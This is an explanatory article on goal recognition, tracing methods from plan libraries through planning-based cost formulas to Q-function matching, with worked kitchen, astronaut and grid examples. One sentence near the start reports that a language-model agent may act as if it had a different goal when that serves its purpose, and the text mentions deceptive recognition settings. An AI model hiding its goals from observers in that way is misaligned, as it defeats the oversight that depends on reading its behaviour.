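# Recognising an agent's goal from its observed behaviour, and the limits of the methods among several agents

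## What is goal recognition, and what does the observer start with?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it has done. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Researchers call this agent the actor and the person or program that draws the inference the observer. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) lists help for disabled people, workplace safety and smart homes among the applications.

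A kitchen is a common test case. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, describe a service robot that must bring a cook the right utensils without interrupting the work or asking for instructions. Suppose the cook could be making breakfast, dinner or a packed lunch, the three possibilities in Ramírez and Geffner's kitchen domain, as described in *Action Graphs for Performing Goal Recognition Design on Human-Inhabited Environments*. The robot's camera shows the cook taking bread out of a cupboard, which could be the start of any of the three meals. Next the cook makes toast, which favours breakfast but does not exclude the others. A lunch box on the counter would then make a packed lunch more likely. The robot cannot wait until the meal is ready, because by then the cook no longer needs the utensils. Vered, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) note in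 *Advances in Goal, Plan and Activity Recognition* that most recognition has to happen before the actor reaches the goal.

Researchers who study trained AI agents care about goal recognition because they can observe an agent's behaviour without access to its internals. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour can mislead, because an agent may fail at a goal for lack of skill, or may act as if it had a different goal when that serves its purpose.

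### The formal problem

Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, define a goal recognition problem by four components, ⟨M, s₀, G, O⟩:

- M is a model of the environment: its properties and the actions that are possible in it. In the kitchen, the model contains the fact that toasting requires bread and turns it into toast.
- s₀ is the initial state, a snapshot of the environment before the actor does anything. The bread is in the cupboard and the toaster is empty.
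- G is the set of candidate goals, here breakfast, dinner and packed lunch. It contains the true goal, g*, but the observer does not know which member that is.
- O is the observation sequence, the ordered record of the actor's behaviour, such as ⟨take bread, make toast⟩.

A planner takes a model, an initial state and a single goal, and produces a course of action. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, called recognition the inverse of that problem, because the observer knows some of the actions and must infer what they were for. Recognition also needs more information, since it involves, as Vered and colleagues note, the observer's own knowledge and the observer's beliefs about what the actor knows.

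An observation may be an action ("take bread"), a state ("the bread is on the counter") or a pair of both. Masters and Vered (2021) explain in *What's the Context?* that when actions have uncertain results, an observer who sees only states cannot tell whether the actor caused a change on purpose. Broken glass on the floor, for example, may come from a throw or a slip. Most records are also incomplete. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the observation percentage, 100 · k/m, where m is the number of actions in the full plan and k is the number the observer receives. Three recorded steps of a ten-step recipe give 30 percent. At low percentages, many candidate goals fit the record, and each further action helps to tell them apart.

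The observer makes the strong assumption that G contains the true goal. If the cook is baking a birthday cake, an observer that ranks the three meals will still put one of them first.

Some methods keep only the candidate goals that are consistent with the record. Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that a record with too many errors may then rule out every goal, while a very short one may rule out none. Other methods rank the goals, which always produces a leader. A probability distribution over G also shows how far ahead the leader is, which helps the robot decide whether to act. If breakfast has a probability of 40 percent, the robot might wait for another observation, and at 98 percent it can fetch the butter knife.

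### Goals, plans, activities and "intentions"

The name "plan recognition" once covered the whole subject. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), quotes a 1978 definition by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson that required the observer to infer the goal and arrange the actions into a plan. Researchers now distinguish three tasks by their inputs and outputs. Activity recognition takes noisy sensor data, such as the kitchen robot's video, and labels each stretch of time with an action, such as cutting or pouring. Goal recognition takes an ordered sequence of these labels and returns the actor's goal, such as the meal the cook is making. Plan recognition takes the same kind of sequence and returns the steps of the plan and their structure, including steps the actor has not yet performed.

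Whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on the level of description. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, give the example of a trip to the bakery. Going to the bakery is one action towards getting bread, but it is also a goal, and leaving the house is an action towards it. Getting bread is in turn an action towards having lunch. Whoever lists the candidate goals therefore has to choose a level of description.

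Titles don't reliably show whether a paper is about plan recognition or goal recognition. Masters and Vered observe that *Plan Recognition as Planning*, the influential 2009 paper by Ramírez and Geffner, is about goal recognition. Other researchers declare the two terms interchangeable. An observer who has identified the plan has also identified the goal, but can identify the goal without knowing the plan. For example, it may be clear that someone is walking to the station but not which of two streets they will take.

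"Intention" is used even more loosely. *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "intention recognition" to cover the recognition of actions, plans and goals. Many authors use it for goal recognition alone, and Van-Horenbeke and Peer cite some who count the whole plan as part of the intention. In language processing, "intent recognition" usually means working out what a person wants from a sentence. Mirsky and colleagues advise against using the term "intention", partly because some philosophers use it to mean a commitment to carrying out a plan, while soldiers use it to mean what the senior officer wanted to happen. In the formal problem, a goal is typically a condition on the state of the world, such as toast being on the table.

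The actor's attitude to the observer also matters. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, like a cook who has forgotten the camera. In intended recognition, the actor cooperates by trying to make the goal easy to infer, for instance by holding up the lunch box. In obstructed recognition, which other authors call adversarial or deceptive, the actor tries to hide the goal or suggest a false one. Kautz traces the terms "keyhole" and "intended" to a 1981 work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. Most research assumes the keyhole case, because the observer can then assume that no action is meant to mislead it. Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that this assumption has left many leading methods vulnerable to misdirection.

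### States, rewards and policies

Much recent work models the environment as a Markov decision process. It borrows this model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines the process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

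A kitchen with seven floor tiles in a row is an example small enough to calculate. The tiles are numbered 1 to 7, with the fridge at tile 1 and the stove at tile 7, and the cook starts on tile 4. The tiles are the states, and "left" and "right" are the actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cook got there.

The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. On a dry floor, "right" from tile 4 leads to tile 5 with probability 1. On a slippery floor it might lead there with probability 0.9 and leave the cook on tile 4 with probability 0.1.

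The reward is a number that the agent receives for a transition. If the goal is the stove, the reward could be 100 for arriving at tile 7 and 0 for every other move. If the goal is the fridge, the agent would receive the 100 for arriving at tile 1 instead. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi treat candidate goals as a set of Markov decision processes with the same transitions and different rewards.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 100 if the next action earns it, 90 if it takes two actions and 81 if it takes three.

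A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A slightly absent-minded cook heading for the stove might go right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 on every tile between the two appliances.

*Reward Machines* (2020) defines the Q-function, Q(s, a), as the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose the floor is dry and the cook, after the first step, always walks straight to the stove. The stove is three steps from tile 4, so Q(4, right) = 100 × 0.9² = 81. A first step to the left adds two steps, one away and one back, so Q(4, left) = 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.61. For a cook who wants the fridge, the two values are swapped. A step to the right therefore fits the stove better than the fridge, and methods that recognise goals from Q-functions use such differences.

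Inverse reinforcement learning starts from similar records of behaviour, but it returns a reward function, while goal recognition returns a label from the list of candidate goals. *GRAIL* (2026) draws this distinction.

Bayes' rule turns the fit between behaviour and goal into a probability. For a candidate goal g and an observation sequence O,

P(g | O) = P(O | g) · P(g) / P(O).

The prior, P(g), is the probability of the goal before any observation. The likelihood, P(O | g), is the probability of the record if the actor is pursuing g. The denominator, P(O), is the same for every goal and makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a cook heading for the stove steps right with probability 0.8, and a cook heading for the fridge does so with probability 0.2. If both goals are equally likely at the start, one step to the right gives the stove a probability of 0.8. If the cook goes to the fridge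 nine times out of ten, the same step gives the stove only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and a second step to the right raises that to 0.64. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, most methods ignore the prior and treat all candidate goals as equally likely. In this example, they would give the stove a probability of 0.8 after the first step instead of 0.31.

### Gaps and errors in the record

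Observations are missing when steps of the actor's behaviour are absent from the record, for example because a camera switches off for a minute while the cook cracks eggs. Under partial observability, the view at each moment does not reveal the full state, as when the camera runs the whole time but cannot see into a covered pan. Masters and Vered illustrate partial observability with games. Chess players can see the whole board, but poker players cannot see each other's hands. The actor's view can be limited as well as the observer's. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor must choose based on what it has seen so far because it cannot observe the full state directly.

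Masters and Vered recommend using "observability" only for what a single observation reveals, and "missing" for gaps in the sequence. Common usage differs. For example, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi test their method under what they call partial observability by deleting random steps from a trajectory, leaving only 10 percent in the hardest case. In the main test, they leave the remaining states and actions intact. Good scores on such a test are evidence that a method tolerates gaps, but not that it works when the observer never sees into the pan, or when the cook cannot see into it either.

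"Noise" is also ambiguous, because people use it for both false observations and suboptimal behaviour. If the camera software reports that the cook took an egg when the cook took an onion, the observation is false. If the cook opens the wrong cupboard and turns back, the observation is correct but the behaviour is suboptimal, meaning that it was not the best way to reach the goal. Masters and Vered reserve "noise" for false observations, and they warn that using the word loosely can lead researchers to believe they have dealt with both problems when they have dealt with only one.

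The noise tests of Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi concern suboptimal behaviour in this sense. The researchers inserted two consecutive non-optimal actions into an optimal plan and then had a planner find the best way to the goal from there. This added four steps to each trajectory, two in the wrong direction and two back. They used only valid actions because most planning-based methods, including the one they used for comparison, would have judged a record with impossible actions to be an impossible plan for the goal. That is a fair reason when comparing methods, but it means the scores measure tolerance of detours and not of sensor errors, such as those from a faulty camera.

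## How were observations matched against plan libraries and planners?

The earliest recognition methods compared the actor's behaviour with a plan library, a stored collection of the ways actors usually pursue each candidate goal. People wrote most of these libraries by hand. In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that a planner could instead work out the plans on demand from a description of the available actions.

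### A small library

A convenient example comes from Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, a paper that they first presented in 1999. An astronaut on an imaginary space station may want to increase the available power, raise the oxygen level or raise the temperature. Part of the library looks like this:

| Goal | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Increase power | Generate more | Open panel 1, start generator B |
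| Increase power | Use less | Open panel 2, then shut off experiments X1 and X2 in either order |
| Raise oxygen level | Generate more | Open panel 1, start generator B, start the oxygen generator |
| Raise temperature | Only one | Check the temperature, raise the thermostat |

To achieve a goal, the astronaut chooses one method and carries out all its steps. Suppose the observer sees the astronaut open panel 1 and start generator B. Those two steps belong to both a method for power and a method for oxygen.

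### The smallest explanation

One way to use a plan library is to reverse its rules, so that an observed action suggests any plan that contains it. Kautz objects that such reversed rules "generate staggering numbers of possible plans". For example, an astronaut's actions might suggest a plan to get power, oxygen or both, and perhaps to warm the cabin as well.

Kautz and Allen's *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986) narrows the possible explanations by keeping only the smallest sets of top-level plans that cover every observed action. After the two steps above, either the power plan or the oxygen plan is enough on its own. If the astronaut then checks the temperature, no single plan covers all three actions, so the smallest explanations contain two plans, one for temperature and one for either power or oxygen.

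The observer can draw any conclusion that holds in all the remaining explanations, without choosing between them. In this case, the observer does not know what the generator is for but can still predict that the astronaut will raise the thermostat.

Kautz and Allen's method counts plans without considering how common they are. On this station, astronauts often need more power before a spacewalk. An observer who knows a spacewalk is coming should therefore favour the power explanation, but the method treats the two explanations as equally good.

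### Scoring explanations with probabilities

Charniak and Goldman's *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition* (1993) addresses this problem. As Goldman and colleagues summarise the argument, plan recognition is a search for the best explanation of some evidence, so Bayes' rule is the right tool. Suppose the astronaut has a 10 percent chance of wanting more power on a given day and, independently, a 2 percent chance of wanting more oxygen, which gives a 0.2 percent chance of wanting both. If the power and oxygen goals are equally likely to lead to the generator, power is about five times as likely as oxygen after the two observed steps. Small explanations therefore tend to be more probable without a separate rule in their favour.

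Charniak and Goldman (1991) did the calculation with Bayesian networks in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*. Each node in such a network is an uncertain statement, such as "the astronaut wants more power", and arrows lead from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Charniak and Goldman used a set of rules to build a network from a knowledge base, then looked for the plans with the highest probability.

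Their main application was understanding stories, where a network of every conceivable plan would be enormous. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (2013) describes a program that expands the network gradually. When it reads "Jack went to the liquor-store", it first adds the hypothesis that Jack is shopping for liquor. It adds the details of that plan only if the hypothesis is probable enough.

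The right conclusion also depends on how the observations were selected, as Charniak and Goldman (2013) pointed out in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, which presents work from 1989. Readers suspect a hanging if a story mentions a rope and then a killing, but people who notice a rope in a real house would barely change their estimate. In the network, this difference depends on E, the prior probability that the rope in the text is the same object as the rope in the hypothetical plan. If there was a hanging, the object in the text may be the rope that was used, with probability E, or an unrelated rope, with a probability of about P(rope), the chance that any given object is a rope. When E equals P(rope), a hanging makes a rope about twice as likely to appear, so seeing one roughly doubles the probability of a hanging. When E is much smaller than P(rope), the rope is probably a coincidence.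 Writers mostly mention things that matter, which justifies a higher E for stories. By the same reasoning, an observer working from a written account should give each detail more weight as evidence than an observer with a camera.

Charniak and Goldman wanted to base their probabilities on statistics but wrote that they had no idea how to collect such statistics. Evaluating the networks was also still too slow for practical use.

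### Recognition as parsing

Geib and Goldman's *A Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on Plan Tree Grammars* (2009) treats recognition as parsing. A plan library can break a goal into methods and the methods into actions, much as a grammar breaks a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. The recogniser reads the observed actions one by one and builds the trees that could have produced them.

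Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008) explain in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* why ordinary parsers don't suit plan recognition. People interleave plans, for example when they look after a child, do the laundry and clean the kitchen at the same time, but they don't interleave sentences. An ordinary grammar also needs 120 rules for a method whose five steps can come in any order, one rule for each order. Geib and colleagues instead use a single rule with a list of ordering constraints.

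Geib and Goldman's recogniser is called PHATT. Each new action can either continue a plan that is already part of an explanation or start a new plan. If an action fits in several places, PHATT copies the explanation and pursues each possibility separately. The probability of a goal g is then the share of the total probability that belongs to explanations containing g:

P(g | O) = Σ P(e, O) over explanations e that contain g / Σ P(e, O) over all explanations e.

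The probability of one explanation is the product of the prior probabilities of its goals, the probabilities of the chosen methods, and the probability that the actor would pick each observed action from those available at the time. Geib and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that all available steps are equally likely. Copying whole trees takes time, so their newer recogniser, Yappr, stores only the parts of each plan that are still to come.

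Because each action has a probability of being picked, the observer can learn from what does not happen. Goldman and colleagues illustrate this with the oxygen generator. Suppose the observer knows that the astronaut wants a warmer cabin and will also use the generator method to get either power or oxygen, which have equal priors. The astronaut opens panel 1, starts generator B, checks the temperature and raises the thermostat.

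- If the second goal is power, the astronaut had two available actions at each of the first two steps. The power plan was then complete, which left only one available action at each of the last two steps. The probability of the sequence is ½ × ½ × 1 × 1 = 1/4.
- If the second goal is oxygen, the astronaut could also have started the oxygen generator at either of the last two steps. The probability is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

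The probability of power has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, although neither of the last two actions had anything to do with power. According to Goldman and colleagues, the earlier methods of Kautz and Allen and of Charniak and Goldman could not infer this because they could not represent that an action had not happened yet.

### When the plan is not in the library

Suppose the astronaut gets extra power by running a cable from a docked spacecraft, an action that no plan in the library contains. Kautz and Allen's method cannot cover this action with any set of plans. Yappr discards every explanation that cannot accommodate an observation, so it ends up with none. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis on this problem, says that systems that rely on a complete set of stored plans "simply fail" when faced with a novel plan.

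That failure is obvious, but an unfamiliar plan made of familiar actions can produce a wrong answer without warning. If the astronaut starts generator B because she has discovered that it warms the cabin, the observer will conclude that her goal is power or oxygen. A warmer cabin is one of the candidate goals, but no stored plan for it includes the generator.

Even an ordinary plan can fall outside a library. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, wrote four libraries for recognising the tactics of a simulated football team, such as a frontal attack or a retreat, and checked four short observation sequences against them. "Run forward, kick" matched a stored plan. "Run forward, turn to player, kick" sounds like an ordinary pass, but it matched none.

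### A domain model in place of the library

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a domain model, a description of the environment and its possible actions. They used STRIPS, a standard planning notation in which a state is a set of facts. Each action lists the facts it requires (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Making toast, for example, makes "there is toast" true and "there is bread" false. Each action also has a cost, which is 1 by default.

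A planner can combine such actions into plans that nobody has stored. It would find the astronaut's cable trick if the domain model included the cable and its effect on the power supply. Somebody still has to write the model, but they describe each action once instead of anticipating every useful combination. Ramírez and Geffner also showed that a plan library can be translated into a planning problem, so their approach includes library-based recognition as a special case.

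The method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it, meaning a plan with the lowest possible cost, contains the observations in the right order. Other actions may come between the observed ones, so the method can handle missing observations. For example, the plan ⟨a, b, c, d, e, a⟩ contains the observation sequence ⟨b, d, a⟩ but not ⟨b, d, c⟩.

In one illustration, an actor starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees the actor go from A to B and, some time later, from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

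### Turning observations into goals

Planners accept goals as input but not records of past actions. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrote the observations as extra goals. For the sequence ⟨take bread, make toast⟩, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add two new facts to the model, "first observation done" and "second observation done". Both are false at the start.
2. Add a copy of "take bread" that has the usual effects and also makes the first new fact true.
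3. Add a copy of "make toast" that also makes the second new fact true, but give it the first new fact as an additional precondition.
4. Add both new facts to the candidate goal, so that "breakfast is ready" becomes "breakfast is ready and both observations are done".

Any plan for the extended goal must include the observed actions in the observed order. If an action occurs twice in the record, each occurrence gets its own name.

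Let c(G) be the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal G, and c(G + O) the cost of the lowest-cost plan for the extended goal. A plan for the extended goal always achieves G too, so c(G + O) is never lower than c(G). If the two costs are equal, one of the lowest-cost plans for G contains the observations, and the observer keeps G. If c(G + O) is higher, every plan for G that contains the observations costs more than c(G). An actor who always plans optimally would not have followed such a plan, so the observer rejects G.

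Ramírez and Geffner work through an example with six lettered blocks in a tower, which from top to bottom are S, T, A, R, E and Y. The actor wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees the actor lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. They report a lowest plan cost of 14 for each word. When the plan must include the observed actions, the lowest cost rises above 14 for "year" and "yeast" but stays at 14 for "tray", so the observer keeps only "tray".

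The last action gives the goal away. There is no T in "year", and in "yeast" the T is at the bottom and can stay on the table, so for both words it is a waste of effort to pick it up again. In "tray" the T belongs on top. (A count by hand gives 16 actions for "tray" instead of 14, but the count is the same with and without the observations, so the test has the same result.)

The exact test is slow. Ramírez and Geffner ran it on 778 block problems with about 20 candidate words each, and it took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per problem. They also tried a rough estimate from "relaxed" plans, which solve a simplified problem where actions never make any fact false. The estimate took less than 0.4 seconds, and its set of surviving goals overlapped with the exact set by 74 to 94 percent, depending on how much of the plan the observer saw. Even the exact test often left several candidates. An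 average of 10 words survived when the observer saw 10 percent of the plan's actions, which in these problems meant about one action, and about two survived when the observer saw half.

### From a yes-or-no test to probabilities

The equal-cost test has no tolerance for detours. One wasted step can eliminate the true goal, and sometimes every goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published a version in 2010 that ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, it compares two costs:

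- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations
- c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not contain them

The cost difference is Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O), where the two terms are the lowest costs of reaching G with and without the observed behaviour. If Δ is large and positive, an actor who wants G has followed a much more costly plan than necessary. If Δ is negative, behaving differently would have cost that actor more.

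To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as cost rises:

P(O | G) = α · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = α · exp(−β · c(G, not O))

Here α is a constant that makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that the observer chooses. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ),

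and because the two probabilities add up to 1,

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each goal. If the priors are equal, the goal with the smallest Δ is the most likely.

The paper's example is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row and may be heading for any of six goals, labelled A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The actor reaches E by an indirect route that is not part of an optimal plan for any of the six goals, so the 2009 test would reject them all.

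After step 6, the cheapest way to reach A that includes the observed moves costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest way that does not include them costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 6 − 2√2, or about 3.17. For C, the difference is only 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are

P(O | A) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.17)) ≈ 0.04

P(O | C) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.83)) ≈ 0.30.

If A and C were the only candidates and had equal priors, C would have a probability of about 0.88. In the full example with six goals, the method favours other goals for much of the walk before it finds the true one, E. A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and only E leads after step 11.

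The choice of β affects how confident the observer becomes. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, explain that a value above 1 penalises even slight detours, while a value between 0 and 1 suits an observer who doubts that the actor is rational. In the comparison between A and C, lowering β to 0.5 reduces the probability of C from 0.88 to 0.70, and raising β to 2 increases the probability to 0.99. With equal priors, β does not change the order of the goals, but it matters when the observer has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

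Ramírez and Geffner chose not to compare c(G, O) with c(G), the lowest cost overall, because that comparison misses some evidence. Suppose an actor can move only horizontally and vertically, and one goal, M, is directly above the start, while L and R are above it to the left and right. The actor's first move is up. This move is on a shortest path to all three goals, so c(G, O) equals c(G) for each and comparing them does not distinguish the goals. But stepping sideways first adds two moves to the path to M, while L and R can each be reached by an equally short path that starts sideways. Δ is therefore −2 for M and 0 for L and R. With β = 1 and equal priors, the probability is about 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for L and R.

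### An approximation in the formula

The formula uses only the costs of the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not, so the number of such plans has no effect. Ramírez and Geffner give an example in which a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations. An actor who chose among the four at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half because the two costs are equal.

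They consider the approximation reasonable when cheap plans are much more likely than expensive ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost. The second condition often fails in open spaces. On a grid without diagonal moves, there are 252 shortest paths to a cell five steps up and five across. A record that fits one of those paths would get the same likelihood as a record that fits 200 of them, because in both cases some shortest paths do not fit the record.

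The model also assumes that each action has a predictable result and that both the actor and the observer know the full initial state. Ramírez and Geffner published an extension that handles hidden states in 2011.

### Speed and accuracy

The 2010 method runs a planner twice for each candidate goal, once for plans that include the observations and once for plans that don't. Twenty candidate words therefore require solving 40 planning problems. But the method works with a standard, unmodified planner, so any progress in planning also benefits recognition.

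Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains with three planner settings. The first always finds an optimal plan. The second uses the planner LAMA to find the best plan it can within 240 seconds for the whole recognition problem. The third uses LAMA in a "greedy" mode that stops at the first plan it finds. The table gives average times and accuracies when the observer saw half of the actor's actions. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among the goals ranked most likely.

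| Domain | Candidate goals | Optimal planner | LAMA, time limit | LAMA, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20 | 1,423 s, 100% | 242 s, 100% | 53 s, 54% |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 on average | 203 s, 100% | 72 s, 100% | 9.2 s, 100% |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 104 s, 100% | 195 s, 100% | 4.4 s, 100% |
| Logistics | 10 | 813 s, 100% | 239 s, 100% | 5.4 s, 100% |
| Campus activities | 2 | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.3 s, 100% | 0.8 s, 80% |
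| Kitchen | 3 | 219 s, 100% | 81 s, 100% | 0.7 s, 100% |

The optimal planner took more than three minutes, too long for a kitchen robot to wait, while the greedy planner took less than a second and was just as accurate when given half of the actions. In block words, however, the greedy planner never ranked the true word among the most likely when given 10 percent of the actions, and did so only 73 percent of the time when given all of them. A greedy plan can cost far more than the lowest-cost plan, and the formula depends on small differences between costs.

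The perfect scores overstate the method's accuracy, because a tie for first place counts as a success. With 10 percent of the actions in block words, the optimal planner also scored 100 percent, but on average six of the 20 words tied for first place. Each row is an average over only 15 problems. The method's main advantage over its predecessor is its tolerance of detours, but Ramírez and Geffner drew the observations in the first four domains from optimal plans. They used suboptimal plans only in the campus and kitchen domains, which have two and three candidate goals. The results are good evidence that the method copes with missing observations, but weak evidence about how it copes with detours when there are many candidate goals.

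### Cheaper and more tolerant methods

Several later methods use the same kind of domain model but avoid some of the planning. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* covers two of the best known. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition* (2017) uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. Having bread, for example, is a landmark for a breakfast of toast. The observer works out each goal's landmarks in advance, then checks what fraction of them the actor has achieved. If a cook has achieved two of the four landmarks for breakfast and one of the five for a packed lunch, breakfast scores 0.5 and the packed lunch 0.2. The observer does not have to run a planner for each goal, and a detour does not remove landmarks that the actor has already achieved. However, the method cannot distinguish between goals with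 the same landmarks, even if the observed route is a much less efficient way to reach one of them.

Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea's *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016) uses top-k planning, in which the planner returns a list of the k best plans. The observer can then add up the probabilities of several plans for the same goal. In the example with four equally good plans, a list of all four would give the correct likelihood of one quarter. The method can also handle false observations. If a camera mistakes an onion for an egg, the cook's real plan does not contain the observed action, and the 2009 and 2010 methods would look for a plan that does. Sohrabi and colleagues instead allow a plan to leave an observation unexplained, but penalise it for doing so. Their method takes more computing time because the planner has to find many good plans instead of one.

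For navigation, Masters and Sardina found a way to do most of the computation in advance. They returned to the simpler difference, c(G, O) − c(G), and proved that it gives the same result as the 2010 formula whenever the observed path is suboptimal for the goal. In that case the cheapest path cannot contain the observations, so c(G, not O) equals c(G). The simpler formula took less than half the time. The two formulas can differ when the observations lie on an optimal path, as in the example with L, M and R, but they argue that this has little effect in navigation.

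They also showed that an observer can rank the destinations from the actor's current location without knowing the route taken so far, because the cost of that route is the same for every destination. Each destination's score is the cost of reaching it from the current location minus the cost of reaching it from the start, and the lowest score marks the most likely destination. Suppose two boarding gates are each 10 minutes from the airport entrance, where a passenger started. If the passenger is now 4 minutes from the first gate and 8 minutes from the second, the scores are −6 and −2, so the first gate is more likely. An airport could calculate these costs for every location before any passenger arrives and then look them up. With the 2010 method, the observer has to solve new planning problems for every goal each time the actor does something. Methods based on Q-functions avoid this by learning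 the value of each action beforehand.

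## How is an observation sequence compared with a set of Q-functions?

Amado and colleagues describe GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning) in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*. It has two stages, and the slowest computation happens in the first, before the actor moves. In this learning stage, a program practises reaching every candidate goal and produces one Q-function for each. In the inference stage, the observer measures how far the observation sequence is from each Q-function and chooses the goal with the smallest distance. Nobody has to write a plan library or list each action's preconditions and effects, because the program learns the actions' values by trying them.

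A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, illustrates the calculations. The actor starts on cell 3 and wants to reach one of the two ends. The observer sees the actor step right from cell 3 and again from cell 4, so the observation sequence is ⟨3, right, 4, right⟩. The second step takes the actor to the right end, so a formula that gives the left end as the goal is flawed.

### Learning a Q-function for each goal

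The learning algorithm has four steps:

1. Take a candidate goal g from the list.
2. Create a reward function that pays a fixed amount for reaching g and nothing for anything else.
3. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm with this reward, and store the resulting Q-function, Q_g.
4. Repeat for the next goal.

Amado and colleagues set the reward to 100 and the discount factor to 0.9. They use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner changes one entry:

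Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose α is 1, every entry starts at 0 and the goal is the right end. The first time the learner steps from cell 4 to cell 5, Q(4, right) becomes 100. The next time it steps right from cell 3, Q(3, right) becomes 0.9 × 100 = 90. The values spread backwards from the goal in this way until they reach every cell.

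| Goal | Q(3, right) | Q(3, left) | Q(4, right) | Q(4, left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 90 | 72.9 | 100 | 81 |
| Left end | 72.9 | 90 | 65.61 | 81 |

The lowest value, 65.61, is for an actor who wants the left end but steps right from cell 4, which leaves four more steps to the goal.

The learner starts by choosing every action at random. The share of random choices then falls steadily to 1 percent, and for the rest it takes the best action it has found so far. Amado and colleagues stop after 500 attempts per goal, whether or not the values have settled, because they only need Q-functions that differ enough for the observer to tell the goals apart, not a program that is good at reaching them.

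A table needs a separate entry for each state and action, so GRAQL works only when both are discrete. Later methods replace the tables with neural networks. Each new goal also needs its own training. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes a version of GRAQL. An example in the paper trains this version for 100,000 steps on each of three goals in a small grid.

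### Choosing the nearest goal

Once the observation sequence arrives, the inference algorithm goes through the candidate goals one by one. It computes the distance between the observations and each Q-function, remembers the goal with the smallest distance so far, and returns that goal at the end:

g* = arg min DISTANCE(Q_g, O), over all candidate goals g.

The comparison requires only a few table lookups and sums for each observation, and the observer never runs a planner. Amado and colleagues acknowledge that learning a Q-function takes more computation than running a planner once for the same goal, but each Q-function is learned only once.

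The formula does not define "distance". Amado and colleagues offer three measures: MaxUtil, KL-divergence and Divergence Point. MaxUtil uses the Q-values directly, and the other two convert them into a policy first.

### MaxUtil: adding up the Q-values

MaxUtil is the sum of the Q-values of all observed pairs of state and action:

MaxUtil(Q_g, O) = Σ Q_g(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The sum is 90 + 100 = 190 for the right end and 72.9 + 65.61, or about 138.5, for the left end. The two steps were worth more to an actor who wanted the right end, so the observer chooses that goal.

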